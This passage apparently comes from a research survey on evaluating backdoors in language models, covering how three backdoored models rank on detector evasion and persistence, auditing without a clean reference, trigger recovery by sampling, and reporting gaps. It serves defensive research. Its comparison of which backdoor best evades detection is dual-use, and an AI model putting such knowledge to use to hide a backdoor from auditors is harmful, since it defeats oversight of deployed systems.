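Model A is the hardest to catch by comparing outputs, but the detector finds it easily and its backdoor soon fades. Model C looks ordinary to the detector but changes the most answers. Model B's backdoor lasts longest, so B is the greatest threat if the user plans 500 rounds of further training, although it is not the best hidden from either test.

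A combined score depends on how much each measure counts. Ranking the models from 1 (best for the attacker) to 3 on each measure and adding the ranks gives 7 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C, so B comes first with the lowest total. If agreement counts four times, the totals are 10 for A, 11 for B and 15 for C, so A comes first. If the detector's ranking counts four times instead, the totals are 16 for A, 11 for B and 9 for C, so C comes first. No choice of weights suits every user, so the evaluator should report the measures separately.

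### When no clean reference exists

Without the clean model, an evaluator cannot directly measure how much behaviour has changed, but can use a separately trained model with the same design and training settings as a substitute. Xu and colleagues did this to estimate how much defences reduce clean accuracy. For defences whose results varied little between seeds, the average error was 0.12 to 0.68 points. That may be good enough for comparing average accuracy, but separately trained models make different mistakes, so they don't reliably show which individual answers a backdoor has changed.

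A related public model can still help find suspicious inputs, for example through activation-matched fine-tuning. The evaluator can also test the suspect model on its own, by removing one phrase from a prompt or adding noise to the weights and looking for unusually large changes in the answer.

An auditor can also sample many outputs and look for recurring phrases. Tanveer sampled 39 outputs from each of two backdoored models without supplying the trigger. The hidden phrase appeared in 31 of the 39 outputs from the model trained on poisoned data, but in none from the model with directly edited weights. But Tanveer already knew which phrase to look for, while an auditor would have to recognise it as suspicious.

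At most, these checks can show that the evaluator found no suspicious behaviour in the inputs tested, which is not enough to conclude that clean behaviour is unchanged.

### What published evaluations leave out

Current guidance covers parts of this procedure. Tajalli and colleagues recommend reporting the attacker's access, the poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate, along with at least one measure each for the trigger, internal activity and weights. Their template includes neither persistence nor agreement with a clean model on each input.

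Reese and colleagues describe BackdoorLLM, a benchmark that provides a standard way to train and test backdoors made by several methods in language models. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) introduces another benchmark, BVBench, for training in which participants hold different information about the same people or items. The researchers recommend reporting both main-task accuracy and attack success rate on a range of datasets. When they compared existing attacks this way, some lowered main-task accuracy, and success rates were less impressive than the original papers had suggested.

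Many studies omit even the basic measures. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Among those from AI conferences, about 48% reported clean accuracy and 65% reported attack success rate. Among those from security conferences, the figures were about 39% and 80%. Only nine papers reported how stealthy the attacks were, and most of the 183 did not discuss how the defence affects a clean model.

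Attack papers usually report clean accuracy, but many of those described in earlier sections lack a harmless control or figures for input-by-input agreement. Xu and colleagues audited six evaluation protocols and found that none included a matched, never-poisoned model. Anyone who has both the clean and backdoored models can calculate the missing agreement figures without further training. Adding a missing control requires a new training run, which is possible only if the original paper gives its settings in full.
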